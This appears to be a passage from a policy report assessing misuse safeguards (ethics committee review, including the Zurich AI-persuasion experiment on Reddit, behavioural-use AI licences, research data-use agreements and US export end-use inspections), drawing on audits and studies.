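| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 23% |
| Sleep boxes for newborn babies | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 35% |
| Blood transfusion practices for premature babies (mystery shopper) | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 32% |

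The last column shows Trace and Kolstoe's measure of consistency, which is the percentage of a committee's points that at least half of the committees also raised. Only one of the 47 committees scored above 50%.

The opinions varied as well. Two committees picked at random from the 15 that reviewed the herbal medicine trial would have given different opinions about half the time, compared with about 40% of the time in the other two exercises. Trace and Kolstoe found no clear reason in the minutes why committees that had similar discussions reached different opinions.

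Some of this disagreement comes from the design. In the Authority's own exercises, the committees knew that nothing depended on their answer and couldn't question the researchers, so a doubt that a short conversation would have settled stayed on the list. The mystery shopper study is closer to real life. There, one committee approved the trial at once, one refused it and ten asked for a written response, after which eight of the ten approved. (The paper's section on limitations gives a different tally, in which every provisional opinion turned into an approval. The version in its results is more detailed and includes the reasons for the refusals.)

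Those reasons support the committees' main defence, which is that reasonable people disagree about ethics. The research team had proposed opt-out consent, which would have enrolled babies unless their parents objected. All three committees that refused considered this unethical, and two of them thought it wrong for any randomised trial. Training or better forms would not necessarily remove this disagreement about values, and it isn't obvious that anyone should want to remove it.

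Other disagreements are harder to defend. In the herbal medicine exercise, committees differed over what counts as storing human tissue under British law, a question that has a correct answer. Many of the other points were matters of taste. Of the 130 themes in that exercise, 37 concerned updates or clarifications to the participants' information sheets, and only a few of these drew agreement from more than a third of the committees. But agreement between committees is a flawed measure, because it penalises a committee for spotting a serious problem that the rest have missed. It would also have rated the three boards in GAO's test as consistent if they had all approved the device with little scrutiny.

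A larger European comparison found much less disagreement about the final decision. Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues (2020), in *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, followed one study of brain injuries through ethics review at 66 hospitals and research centres in 18 countries. Some centres shared a board's decision, so there were fewer than 66 separate reviews. No board rejected the study, which mainly collected data, blood samples and scans from patients and did not test a treatment.

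The boards agreed on little else. Those in 14 countries classed the study as purely observational, France and Hungary classed it as an intervention, and the Netherlands and Serbia put it somewhere in between. Eight countries gave their first approval after one round of review, six after two rounds and four after three. The median wait for permission to start was 114 days. Waits ranged from one day in Serbia and Romania to 535 days at one British centre, and the shortest wait within Britain was 58 days.

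These delays don't measure how strict the reviewers were. In Norway and Denmark, the researchers accounted for about two-thirds of the time before the main approval, mostly because they had to answer questions. And since every board eventually accepted this low-risk study, the comparison can't show how the same boards would treat a dangerous one. Together with the English exercises, it suggests that reviewers tend to reach the same decision on easy cases and split on contentious ones. That is a problem for anyone who relies on review to prevent misuse, because a plan for misuse that reaches a reviewer has probably been made to look borderline or safer.

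Disagreement between reviewers also helps applicants who can choose among them. If one of the three committees that refused the transfusion trial had seen it first, and the researchers had then picked another of the 12 at random, they would have had an 82% chance of approval. Timmers and colleagues warn that long delays may push researchers towards boards they consider quicker and less strict.

Since 2020 the health department has required studies that it supports at more than one American institution to use a single review board. This prevents boards from contradicting one another, but it also means that no second board can catch what the first one missed. A study's sponsor may now care a good deal about which board reviews it.

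### Advice without force: the Zurich experiment

A reviewer can know who the applicant is, spot the problem in the plan and still fail to prevent it. This happened at the University of Zurich, where researchers wanted to know how well AI-written arguments change people's minds. Over about four months from late 2024, their accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some of the comments claimed a false personal history, such as being a rape victim or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told its moderators only after the experiment was over.

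A faculty ethics committee had considered the plan in April 2024. According to the university, the committee warned that the study was exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This was good advice, and it covered most of what people later objected to. But the university said the committee's assessments were recommendations with no legal force, and that the researchers were responsible for how they carried out the project.

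The moderators reported that the researchers then switched from the general values-based arguments the committee had seen to arguments tailored to each user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics, as inferred by software from the user's earlier posts. The researchers did not consult the committee again. Even binding approval would have covered only the original plan, and the committee would have needed some way to learn about the change.

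The researchers replied that they could not have measured persuasion realistically if people had known they were arguing with a machine, and that a person had checked each comment for harmful content before it was posted. The first argument has some force, because telling participants in advance would have changed what the experiment measured. But the committee should be the one to weigh that argument, and the Zurich arrangement allowed the researchers to weigh it themselves.

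After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the committee's chair told them that the lead researcher had received a formal warning and that the committee had no legal power to stop publication. The chair also said the committee would scrutinise such studies more strictly in future and coordinate with online communities beforehand. The researchers decided not to publish, but the people on the forum had already been part of the experiment.

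Under the American rules described above, a board can withhold approval of a device trial until the researchers make the changes it recommends. AI companies that vet users of restricted models have a similar power, because they can refuse to switch on access. The device trial still went wrong because the board did not know it should refuse, whereas the Zurich experiment went wrong because the committee saw the difficulty but could only advise.

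### Do ethics boards protect participants?

Covert tests and comparisons show how reviewers behave, but not whether their reviews make research participants safer. GAO's 2023 report found that neither of the two federal bodies that oversee American boards, the Food and Drug Administration and the health department's Office for Human Research Protections, had assessed this. Official bodies had been urging the government to find a way to do so since 1998.

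The two agencies do check whether boards follow the rules. Each year between 2010 and 2021, the Food and Drug Administration inspected about 13% of the organisations that run boards, and the Office for Human Research Protections inspected less than 1%. Only 4% of the Food and Drug Administration's inspections found problems serious enough for official action. When it sent a warning or imposed restrictions, the most common faults were poor minutes and missing written procedures. These rules matter, but a board can keep excellent minutes of a terrible decision, such as the minutes that called GAO's device "probably very safe".

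It is hard to judge an ethics board even after something has gone wrong. Between 2004 and 2009, 22 American sites took part in a trial that randomly assigned premature babies to higher or lower oxygen levels, both within professional guidelines. Babies who received less oxygen had lower rates of a disease that can cause blindness, but significantly more of them died. In 2013, the Office for Human Research Protections concluded that the lead site's board had approved consent forms that failed to describe these risks. It then paused enforcement while it worked out which risks a board should count as "reasonably foreseeable", and was still finalising that guidance in January 2023. Meanwhile, the trial's results had led American paediatricians to change their advice on oxygen. The trial can therefore be cited both as evidence that boards fail participants and as an example of the medical knowledge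 that would be lost if a board refused such a study.

Academic research on ethics review has mostly measured things other than its effectiveness. In *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015) found 198 empirical studies of ethics review, published between 1979 and 2014, but no controlled trial of any review procedure. About three-quarters of the studies examined administrative processes, such as how long a decision took or how often a board met, and about half reported the views of board members. Only seven studied research participants. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined those terms in a measurable way.

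Boards have a reasonable explanation for part of this gap. Most research on people can't go ahead without approval, so there is no comparable group of unreviewed studies. A count of refusals would also miss much of what boards do. In the mystery shopper study, nine of the 12 committees objected to wording about the benefits of taking part because they thought it might put pressure on parents, and eight of them accepted a revised version. If the change helped some parents choose more freely, that was a benefit of review, but a count of refusals would not show it because the trial went ahead. GAO also points out that a board is only one of several safeguards, so its contribution is hard to separate from that of a careful researcher or sponsor.

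This explains why no one has compared review with no review, but not why no one has compared different kinds of review. An authority could randomly assign applications to a board that checks credentials or one that doesn't, or have them decided either in a meeting with the researchers or on paper. Neither trial would leave any participant unprotected.

The government has moved slowly since GAO's 2023 report. A federal advisory committee issued recommendations on measuring effectiveness in October 2023, and the two agencies formed a working group and consulted 21 other departments and agencies. The Food and Drug Administration also found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. GAO's recommendations page still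 lists all four as open, with two partly addressed, and records no progress since June 2024. Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, a policy brief from an American philanthropy, asks Congress to require the health department to develop specific measures.

GAO suggested, among other measures, sending boards mock protocols to see whether they notice the main ethical problems. This would turn the 2009 test from an exposé into a survey. If the agencies sent a flawed protocol to 100 randomly chosen boards and a third approved it, they could estimate the approval rate for that protocol to within about nine percentage points. Repeating the test with a harmless study submitted under a false identity would show separately how often boards notice an impostor.

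## Written conditions: responsible-AI licences and data-use agreements

An ethics board reads an application and then attaches conditions to its approval. A developer who releases a model under a behavioural-use licence requires no application and relies on the conditions alone. These licences therefore show how well a written promise can prevent misuse when nobody has vetted the person making it. Research archives use data-use agreements to impose similar conditions on people who want genetic or medical records, but only after reviewing each applicant.

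### What the licence forbids

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) studied 308 behavioural-use licences that people wrote with an online generator over 14 months. The generator puts ten prohibitions into every licence, including bans on using the model for warfare, for predicting that someone will commit a crime, or for imitating a real person's voice without consent. Users can add up to 15 more. The most popular addition, in a quarter of the licences, forbids intentionally deceiving other people.

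Few of these uses leave a trace the developer could find. A court could probably decide whether a company had built a weapon, but someone would first have to discover that the weapon contained the model. Enforcing a ban on intentional deception also requires proof that the user meant to deceive.

Some prohibitions may deter people with legitimate purposes. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that a blanket ban on medical diagnosis could do social harm if many developers adopted it. They also point to a term in the licence for Llama 3.2, one of Meta's open-weight language models, that forbids users to circumvent its safety measures. The term makes no exception for researchers who want to test those measures in good faith, so it may deter them from doing so, which would have the same effect as a false refusal.

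Other licences besides BigScience's also impose a duty to pass the restrictions on. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, compared eight licences or licence families and found this duty in all of them. The idea comes from copyleft software licences, which require programmers who build on free code to share their own work on the same terms.

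A breach is supposed to end the user's permission. Meta's Llama licences let the company terminate the agreement with a user who breaks it, and the user must then delete the model. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of certain generative systems to make licensees preserve a hidden marker in the system's output. If a licensee disables the marker, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out, and the act then relies on the licensee to stop using the system.

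### One breach, from discovery to remedy

Suppose a small laboratory releases an image generator under a licence that forbids sexual images of real people without their consent. Someone copies the model to another website without the licence. A man downloads that copy, makes fake nude pictures of a colleague and posts them online.

The colleague is likely to notice the pictures first, but she may not know which model made them, and the laboratory may never hear about them. McDuff and colleagues write that tools for tracking adherence to these licences are "severely lacking". Software can scan published code to check whether a program uses a restricted model, but it is much worse at determining how the owner uses the program. Watermarks in a model's output and fingerprints in the model itself might eventually help to trace misuse. For now, McDuff and colleagues suggest a public forum for complaints,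 an idea borrowed from the open-source community.

If the laboratory does find out, it can try to sue, though it has suffered little direct harm. The colleague has the strongest reason to act, but she generally can't sue under the licence because she isn't a party to it. She has to rely on whatever privacy or criminal law applies where she lives.

The man never agreed to a contract that the laboratory could sue him for breaching, because the copy he downloaded came with no terms. The person who removed the licence probably agreed to it, so the laboratory may have a claim against that person, but they may be anonymous or have no money. This gap is common, since Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the terms altered or missing.

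Copyright would solve this problem because it binds people who never agreed to anything. If the laboratory owned the copyright in the model, everyone would need its permission to copy the model, and it could withhold permission from anyone who broke the rules. An American appeals court accepted this reasoning for open-source software in 2008. The approach works only if the court treats the broken rule as a condition of the copyright permission. If the rule is only a separate promise about behaviour, the laboratory can sue only for breach of contract.

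McDuff and colleagues list two remedies: an injunction ordering the licensee to stop using the licensor's intellectual property, and compensation for the damage. Neither fits this case well. The laboratory gave its model away for free, so it would struggle to prove a financial loss from the pictures. An injunction would have some value once a court had identified the man, because it could threaten him with punishment if he continued, but it couldn't remove the model from computers the court doesn't know about.

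### Who owns the weights?

A developer can use copyright to enforce a licence only if it owns a copyright in the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think American copyright law probably doesn't protect weights.

Henderson and Lemley's main argument is that copyright requires a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office announced that it would not register material produced by a machine without human creative input. It compared a person prompting an AI system to a client instructing an artist. Henderson and Lemley extend this comparison to training, where engineers choose the data and the method but an automated process sets the individual weights. The weights are also arguably a functional part of a machine, and copyright doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation.

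A reasonable objection is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, even though people can't read it and a program called a compiler generates it. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code a programmer wrote by hand, whereas nobody wrote an earlier version of the weights. That is a real difference, but a court could still decide that choosing the data and steering the training involved enough human creativity to protect the weights.

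A developer might instead claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. Most developers don't own that data, and gathering whatever is available on the internet may not be creative enough to earn protection. A company that authors and artists are suing for copying their works would also help their case by saying that its model stores those works.

Even if a user clicked "I agree", federal copyright law can override the contract if it would create something like copyright where none exists. American courts disagree about when this happens. One appeals court held in 1996 that an agreement between two parties is different enough from copyright to survive, and several others have followed it. In 2022 another court rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had broken the site's terms by copying the transcriptions. The court thought Genius was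 using a contract to claim an owner's rights over lyrics it didn't own.

Bans on harmful use have a better chance of holding up in court than most other terms. A rule against impersonating people is about deception rather than copying, so a judge may see it as different from copyright. Henderson and Lemley think narrow, specific rules of this kind might survive in a case against someone who had actually accepted them. They are much more doubtful about terms that forbid users to build competing models. But companies have a stronger commercial reason to enforce these terms, so the terms most likely to reach a court may be the ones that do least to prevent misuse.

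AI companies may not want the courts to settle whether terms of use are enforceable. Many of them trained their models on material from websites whose terms forbade it. If a company persuaded a judge to enforce terms of use strictly, others could cite the ruling against it.

### What developers have done about breaches

In December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms, though they thought there were obvious test cases. The licences for Stable Diffusion, a family of open image generators, generally contain terms that would prohibit sexual images of people who haven't consented, yet many people had used the models to make them. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used open models to make such images, but the suit was based on California's business law, not the licence.

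Developers had tried measures short of a lawsuit. After the first Llama model leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted unofficial copies. These requests claimed copyright infringement, so they depended on the same uncertain ownership of the weights. Some recipients contested the requests, copies kept spreading, and Meta eventually gave up.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from an academy of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model into a chatbot for military use. Meta's terms forbade military applications. The company replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and against its policy. It also said that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was spending so heavily on AI.

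Both replies may be true, but neither changed what the researchers could do with their copy. The case came to light through the researchers' own academic papers, not through monitoring by Meta. To enforce its terms, Meta would have needed a court with jurisdiction over a Chinese military institution. Meta's second reply, the displacement argument, makes the licence look as unimportant as the breach.

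Enforcement is much simpler when a model stays on the company's own computers. In January 2024 OpenAI banned a developer who had used its technology to build a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president. OpenAI's written terms told the developer what it prohibited. Because OpenAI controlled the computers, it could enforce those terms by closing the account, without having to prove that it owned a copyright or had suffered damage.

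### Companies with lawyers

Supporters of behavioural-use licences reasonably reply that many users obey a contract without being sued. McDuff and colleagues, several of whom belong to the initiative that promotes these licences, argue that the restrictions deter misuse even without aggressive enforcement. Companies employ lawyers to ensure they comply with the agreements they accept, including open-source software licences.

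Henderson and Lemley partly concede this. They agree that a corporate user may follow the terms to avoid a long and expensive court case, even one it would probably win. They also cite research showing that people feel bound by unenforceable contracts. An employee who objects to a harmful project could point to the licence, and a cautious manager might listen.

Some evidence suggests that company lawyers take the terms seriously. BigCode, a research collaboration that built open models for writing software, tested clauses of its licence against commercial contracts before releasing it. OECD's *Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* (2023) explains that companies' legal teams might struggle to interpret the restrictions or match them with wording in their existing contracts. The duty to pass the restrictions on might also force a company to rewrite agreements with its own customers.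 BigCode therefore let companies present the restrictions in their own format, as long as the companies respected them, which would have been unnecessary if companies simply ignored the terms.

But this evidence also shows that the burden falls on established businesses with reputations and assets to protect, since they are the companies most likely to read the licence and perhaps avoid the model because of it. A fraudster has no legal department to review the licence, and an anonymous person who downloads a model faces an expected penalty close to zero.

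Nobody has measured how much these licences deter companies. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four people who had released projects under them. The interviews help explain why developers choose the licences but can't show what users do. A better study would compare how companies use two similar models, one with restrictions and one without, but it would need access to business decisions that companies rarely publish.

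The stronger case for licences may be that other rules don't yet exist. McDuff and colleagues argue that legislation moves more slowly than AI develops, and that a developer may know about a weakness in a particular model that no general law would cover. For example, a translation system that makes frequent mistakes is fine for reading a menu but dangerous for medical records. Henderson and Lemley still prefer legislatures to decide which uses to ban, because laws go through a political process whereas companies write their terms alone. But they acknowledge that the US Constitution prevents the government from banning some hate speech and disinformation that a private contract could forbid.

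### Adoption is not compliance

Supporters also point to how many developers use these licences. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Almost 650,000 had a licence, and more than a million had none. They found behavioural-use licences on 12.1% of models and open-source licences without use restrictions on 61.5%. These shares only make sense as percentages of the licensed models, which would mean about 79,000 models with use restrictions and 400,000 without.

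The researchers describe adoption as growing. The number of models with use restrictions has grown, but their share of licensed models probably has not. In January 2024 the researchers counted about 174,000 licensed models, of which 24.0% carried a RAIL licence and another 2% the Llama 2 licence. If the categories are comparable, models with use restrictions rose from about 45,000 to 79,000 over the next 16 months, while their share of licensed models fell by half. The result depends heavily on what counts as a use restriction. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) classified 19.0% of the licensed models in their data as having licences written specially for machine learning.

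Developers can also change their licence terms between releases. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its V3 model with use restrictions but released its later R1 model under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that allows almost any use. Stable Diffusion went from a restricted licence to an open-source one and back. Anyone who dislikes the conditions on one model can often find another without them.

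None of these figures measures whether users comply. A licence count records how many developers set conditions on use, and it would be the same if every user ignored those conditions. McDuff and colleagues therefore want tools that track adherence as well as adoption.

The closest measure of compliance is whether people pass the licence terms on. Jewitt and colleagues searched GitHub, a website where programmers publish code, for projects that used any of about 9,000 popular models from Hugging Face. They analysed the code to confirm that each project loaded the model rather than just mentioning it in a comment. They then compared the licence files of the remaining 136,375 projects with the models' licences. When a model had a licence written for machine learning, which typically limits use, only 0.4% of the projects kept that kind of licence. Most had an ordinary open-source licence that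 lets people do almost anything.

Jewitt and colleagues conclude that 35.5% of the links between a model and a project break the model's licence. The figure depends on the rules used to decide which licences conflict. The researchers wrote their own rules, which account for the restrictions in AI licences. Under the European Commission's rules, designed for ordinary software, only 3.2% of the same links were violations. The Commission's rules ignore use restrictions and so don't count dropping them as a violation, which means the lower figure doesn't show that the higher one is wrong.

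The 35.5% also calls for caution because many of these projects probably don't contain the model. Their code downloads it from Hugging Face, where the original licence may still be displayed. A programmer who puts an open-source licence on such a project has perhaps given people the wrong impression about the model, but hasn't necessarily distributed a copy without its terms. Jewitt and colleagues calculate that choosing a more suitable licence would fix 86.4% of the conflicts, which suggests carelessness more than bad intent.

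Programmers are just as careless with licences that require very little. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined models and applications under three common open-source licences, including MIT. These licences allow almost any use as long as people keep the licence text and a notice naming the copyright owner. About 96% of the models didn't include the full licence text. Among applications built on models that had both the text and the notice, only 5.75% preserved the notice.

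Complete paperwork accompanied the programmers' own code in 74.2% of the applications, so they knew how to write a proper licence, but they rarely carried over anyone else's. The 0.4% figure therefore probably doesn't mean that people object to rules against misuse. If hardly anyone copies a notice that takes almost no effort to copy, a duty to pass on a page of restrictions will often fail at the first step, and the next user may never learn that the restrictions exist.

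Audits of licence files can show whether the licence terms reached the next user, but they can't show what that user did with the model. Almost all of the projects that lost the terms may be harmless, and someone who kept them could be using the model to defraud people.

### When the licensee is reviewed and also signs

Data-use agreements avoid several of these problems because the archive knows who has signed. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs dbGaP, an archive of genetic and health data from many studies. A researcher who wants restricted data submits a request describing the planned project, which an official at their institution also signs. An NIH committee then checks whether the project fits what the participants consented to. The agreement forbids users from identifying participants or sharing the data with anyone outside the approved project.

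UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic information on about half a million British volunteers, also approves each project and makes the researcher's institution sign an agreement. In both archives, a named person and their employer are therefore responsible for any breach, and the archive can refuse further access without first winning a copyright case.

Researchers have broken data-use agreements. In 2009, researchers at Yale retracted a paper on the genetics of addiction because they had published results from the genetic database dbGaP before an embargo ended. The embargo gave the scientists who had collected the data time to publish first. The breach was visible in the paper, and the main harm was to those scientists' head start.

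A more serious case involved a tenured professor at Cleveland State University who used restricted dbGaP data in research on race and intelligence. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that other academics complained after the work appeared. NIH concluded that he had broken its rules and cut off his access. The university, which had signed the agreement and had its own access to protect, dismissed him in 2022. Dismissal is a severe penalty for an academic, and far harsher than anything a developer had imposed under a behavioural-use licence by the end of 2024.

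But NIH acted only after publication. The committee had approved access on the basis of a written purpose, and the agreement gave NIH grounds to punish the professor but no way to see what he was doing. Academics are unusually easy to catch because they normally want to publish. A licensee who wanted to use the data privately or sell it would have no reason to disclose what they were doing.

Data providers can struggle even to establish whether a breach has happened. In October 2024 the Guardian and the campaign group Hope Not Hate published undercover recordings in which members of a "race science" network said they had obtained UK Biobank data. UK Biobank said its investigation found no evidence that unapproved researchers had received its restricted data. The claim may have been a boast, or the group may have meant summary results that anyone can download. An archive can check its list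 of approved users, but once it has sent data to hundreds of institutions, it can't easily rule out that someone on the list gave a copy to someone else.

UK Biobank has since moved most researchers onto its own online platform, where they analyse the data without downloading it. The agreement still sets out what they may do, but UK Biobank no longer relies on the agreement alone to keep the data in one place.

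## Inspections after delivery

Unlike UK Biobank's data, which could stay on the Biobank's own platform, an exported machine leaves the country, so someone usually has to visit the buyer to find out what happened to it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security calls this visit an end-use check. Officials completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), according to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress*.

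Only 54 of these were pre-licence checks. The other 1,786, or 97%, were post-shipment verifications, made after the goods had left the country. The bureau processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, so it made roughly one pre-licence check for every 565 applications. Officials therefore decide nearly every application without seeing the buyer's premises, and use inspections mostly to check afterwards whether they were right.

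### One check in five steps

Suppose an American company has shipped electronic components to a distributor in Hong Kong, and the Russian army could use them in guided weapons. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) describes how the bureau would check the distributor.

An export compliance specialist first searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments, then asks a supervisor to approve a check. The bureau also checks some controlled goods that companies may export without a licence.

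The specialist then notifies the distributor, the local government or both, and an export control officer arranges the visit with the US embassy. The specialist also tries to get the invoice, shipping documents and pictures of the product from the exporter, so that the officer knows what to look for.

During the inspection, the officer visits the distributor, tries to account for the components and collects evidence. In the fourth step, documentation, the specialist has five days to enter the results and a recommended rating in the bureau's case system. A supervisor then decides the final rating, and the specialist acts on it in the last step, reporting.

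| Rating | Meaning | What the specialist should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer is using the goods as the licence and the regulations allow | Nothing |
| Unfavourable | There are signs of diversion, unauthorised use or another violation | Put the parties on the watch list and open an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, for example because the company refused or the officer could not find it | Put the parties on the watch list and consider nominating them for the Unverified List |

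Companies on the internal watch list get closer screening the next time their names appear on a licence application. The Unverified List is public, so American sellers can also see that the bureau could not confirm that a foreign company is legitimate.

A favourable rating may not establish where the goods ended up. According to a February 2025 GAO report on firearms exports, officials may check any party to a transaction, including a freight company. Such a check might confirm only that the freight company passes goods on properly. Similarly, the Hong Kong distributor has probably sold the components by the time the officer arrives and can only show who bought them.

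### Inspecting by permission

Export control officers have law enforcement backgrounds but no police powers abroad. The bureau posts them to embassies as commercial officers and treats their checks as compliance visits. They need the buyer to let them in and the local government to let them work. Advance notice helps an honest company find its paperwork, but a dishonest one can use the time to borrow the goods back or prepare a substitute, such as the replica servers that an inspector allegedly saw in a chip-smuggling case.

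Many buyers refuse inspection. The State Department, which licenses exports of weapons and other defence goods, has its own inspection programme called Blue Lantern. The department closed more than 350 checks in fiscal 2025 and rated 27% of them unfavourable, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of its annual report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The most common reason for an unfavourable rating was that the foreign party refused to cooperate, which happened in 55 cases, up from 32 the year before. In 20 cases officials couldn't confirm that the party had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they couldn't confirm that it existed.

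A company that refuses an inspection may be protecting trade secrets, or its own government may have told it not to cooperate, so a refusal doesn't prove diversion. The licensor's main response is to withhold future goods, which is little threat to a front company.

Governments also refuse inspections. According to the Swiss government, since November 2012 Switzerland has been able to reserve a right of inspection when it licenses an arms export. The buyer declares that it won't re-export the weapons, and Swiss officials can later visit to check. In 2024 they did so in Bangladesh, Malta, Croatia, Serbia, Cyprus and India. Their task is simpler than an American officer's task of inspecting civilian electronics, because they mainly need to confirm that the weapons are still in the country. But Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors* reports that when they visited Jordan in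 February 2025, Jordan did not let them inspect certain weapons, and they found "no trace" of some others.

War can stop visits. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the State Department suspended routine Blue Lantern checks there and relied on the Ukrainian embassy in Washington to verify transactions, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report*. Limited site visits resumed in fiscal 2023.

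Ukraine also provides the best evidence that more effort can improve inspections. The Defense Department separately tracks certain sensitive weapons that the US government supplies to other governments. The Intercept (2025) reports that the department's watchdog first found shortfalls in this tracking, then found marked improvement after the department expanded its monitoring and added staff. But the Ukrainian government had strong reasons to cooperate, unlike a company diverting components to Russia. Tracking weapons is also only part of preventing their misuse.

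### The Russia and Belarus audit

In February 2022 the United States imposed strict controls on exports to Russia and Belarus. The bureau now denies licence applications for the restricted goods as a matter of policy, so its specialists look for shipments that might reach the two countries through other countries. The May 2026 audit examined how well they did this in fiscal 2022 and 2023, when officers carried out 676 checks related mainly to Russia or Belarus.

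| Rating | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Total | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 143 | 401 | 544 | 80% |
| Unfavourable | 2 | 36 | 38 | 6% |
| Unverified | 29 | 65 | 94 | 14% |
| All checks | 174 | 502 | 676 | 100% |

Unfavourable results rose from 1% of checks in the first year to 7% in the second. Specialists may have become better at choosing targets, or more companies may have been diverting goods, and the ratings alone don't show which.

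The auditors interviewed all eight specialists who chose the checks and found that each worked differently. One searched shipments up to 12 months old, and another went back five years. Most did not know about or use the bureau's main guidance on which transactions count as high risk, and none carried out a risk assessment. They searched millions of shipping records mostly by hand, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". Some new specialists lacked the clearance to search certain systems and had to work from spreadsheets that colleagues had prepared.

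The auditors also reviewed 157 files and found that 111 of them, or 71%, lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence in the case system. They had included all 132 files with an unfavourable or unverified rating but only 25 favourable ones, which they chose themselves, so the percentage can't be generalised to all the bureau's files. When asked, specialists produced additional documents from outside the system for 79 of the 111 files, but for seven checks they could find no documents, not even the officer's report of the visit.

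The guidance explicitly required only that report, so many of the gaps didn't break any written rule. But the supervisor decides the final rating from what is in the system. If the photographs and invoices are in a specialist's email, the supervisor can't tell whether they contradict the report.

The figures on follow-up are more reliable because the auditors examined every bad result. Specialists had opened no investigative lead for seven of the 38 unfavourable checks. Of the 94 unverified parties, they never put 15 on the watch list and added 19 only after the auditors asked about them. The bureau told the auditors that a company should go on the list within days, but in 23 cases it took more than a year, including one that took 706 days. Until a company was listed, an official screening a new application that named it would have found no warning from the failed check.

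Specialists nominated even fewer companies for the public list. None of the 29 unverified parties from fiscal 2022 went on it, and only eight of the 65 from fiscal 2023 did. Nomination is optional, but specialists admitted that they should have nominated parties in 19 of the cases. In one of these cases, a company supposedly based in Hong Kong had no premises there and didn't respond to the bureau. The officer recommended listing it, but no one followed up, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

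### The bureau's defence

The bureau accepted that its procedures needed work but defended the checks themselves. It argued that they were effective, since almost 20% of those aimed at Russia and Belarus had ended in an unfavourable or unverified rating. That share is correct (132 of 676, or 19.5%), but officers could not complete 94 of the 132 checks, and only 38 turned up signs of a violation. The auditors' summary of the bureau's argument mistakenly describes all 132 results as unfavourable.

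An incomplete check can still be useful. If it shows that a buyer has no office at its stated address, that is a good reason to stop selling to the buyer. But this information can prevent misuse only if it reaches the people who handle the next sale, and specialists often failed to pass it on.

The bureau also pointed out that it has few staff. It had 11 export control officers abroad during the audit period, and GAO counted 11 such positions in October 2024. In fiscal 2025, officers carried out about 88% of the 1,840 checks. If there were still 11 officers, each averaged about 147 checks, or nearly three a week. They also advise foreign companies on the rules and work with local governments.

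The auditors recommended that the bureau determine how many high-risk shipments it should check. The bureau refused, saying that an arbitrary number would push officers to rush. The auditors replied that the bureau's annual performance plan already sets targets for checks. The bureau's worry is reasonable, because the quickest way to meet a quota is to visit companies that are nearby and cooperative. But the bureau could estimate the need without setting a quota, and without an estimate it can't show whether 11 officers are nearly enough or far too few.

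Commerce has also resisted broader workforce planning at the Bureau of Industry and Security. GAO reported in June 2025 that the bureau's funding had roughly doubled since 2013 and its funded positions had grown from 403 to 585, but that it had last planned for its whole workforce in 2016. Commerce agreed to write a long-term plan, then told GAO in December 2025 that it did not intend to respond further to the recommendations. Meanwhile, Congress has provided money specifically for more export control officers.

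### China and Hong Kong: one in 14,600

In June 2026 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General published a second report, on trade with China and Hong Kong. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covers 642 post-shipment verifications that the bureau approved between fiscal 2020 and 2024. The United States recorded about 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong over those five years, so the bureau selected about one in 14,600 for a visit.

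This ratio exaggerates the gap, because the 9.35 million includes every export. The bureau objected to a similar comparison in the first audit, noting that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm products, pose no security risk. The auditors answered that the bureau still needed a better way to find risky shipments, which is true but doesn't make total exports the right denominator.

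How much the total number of exports matters depends on the share that deserve an inspector's attention, which the auditors don't give. Suppose the bureau chose only from that group. If the share were 1%, or about 93,500 exports, the bureau would have selected one in 146 of them, which is still thin coverage. If it were 0.1%, the bureau would have selected about one in 15, which would be respectable. A visit to one buyer may also reveal something about its other purchases, so the bureau may have reached a larger share of risky buyers than of risky shipments.

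The ratio is more useful for comparing years. The number of verifications rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023, then fell to 174, while total exports changed much less. Coverage therefore roughly quadrupled in fiscal 2023, but even at that peak it was only about one export in 8,000.

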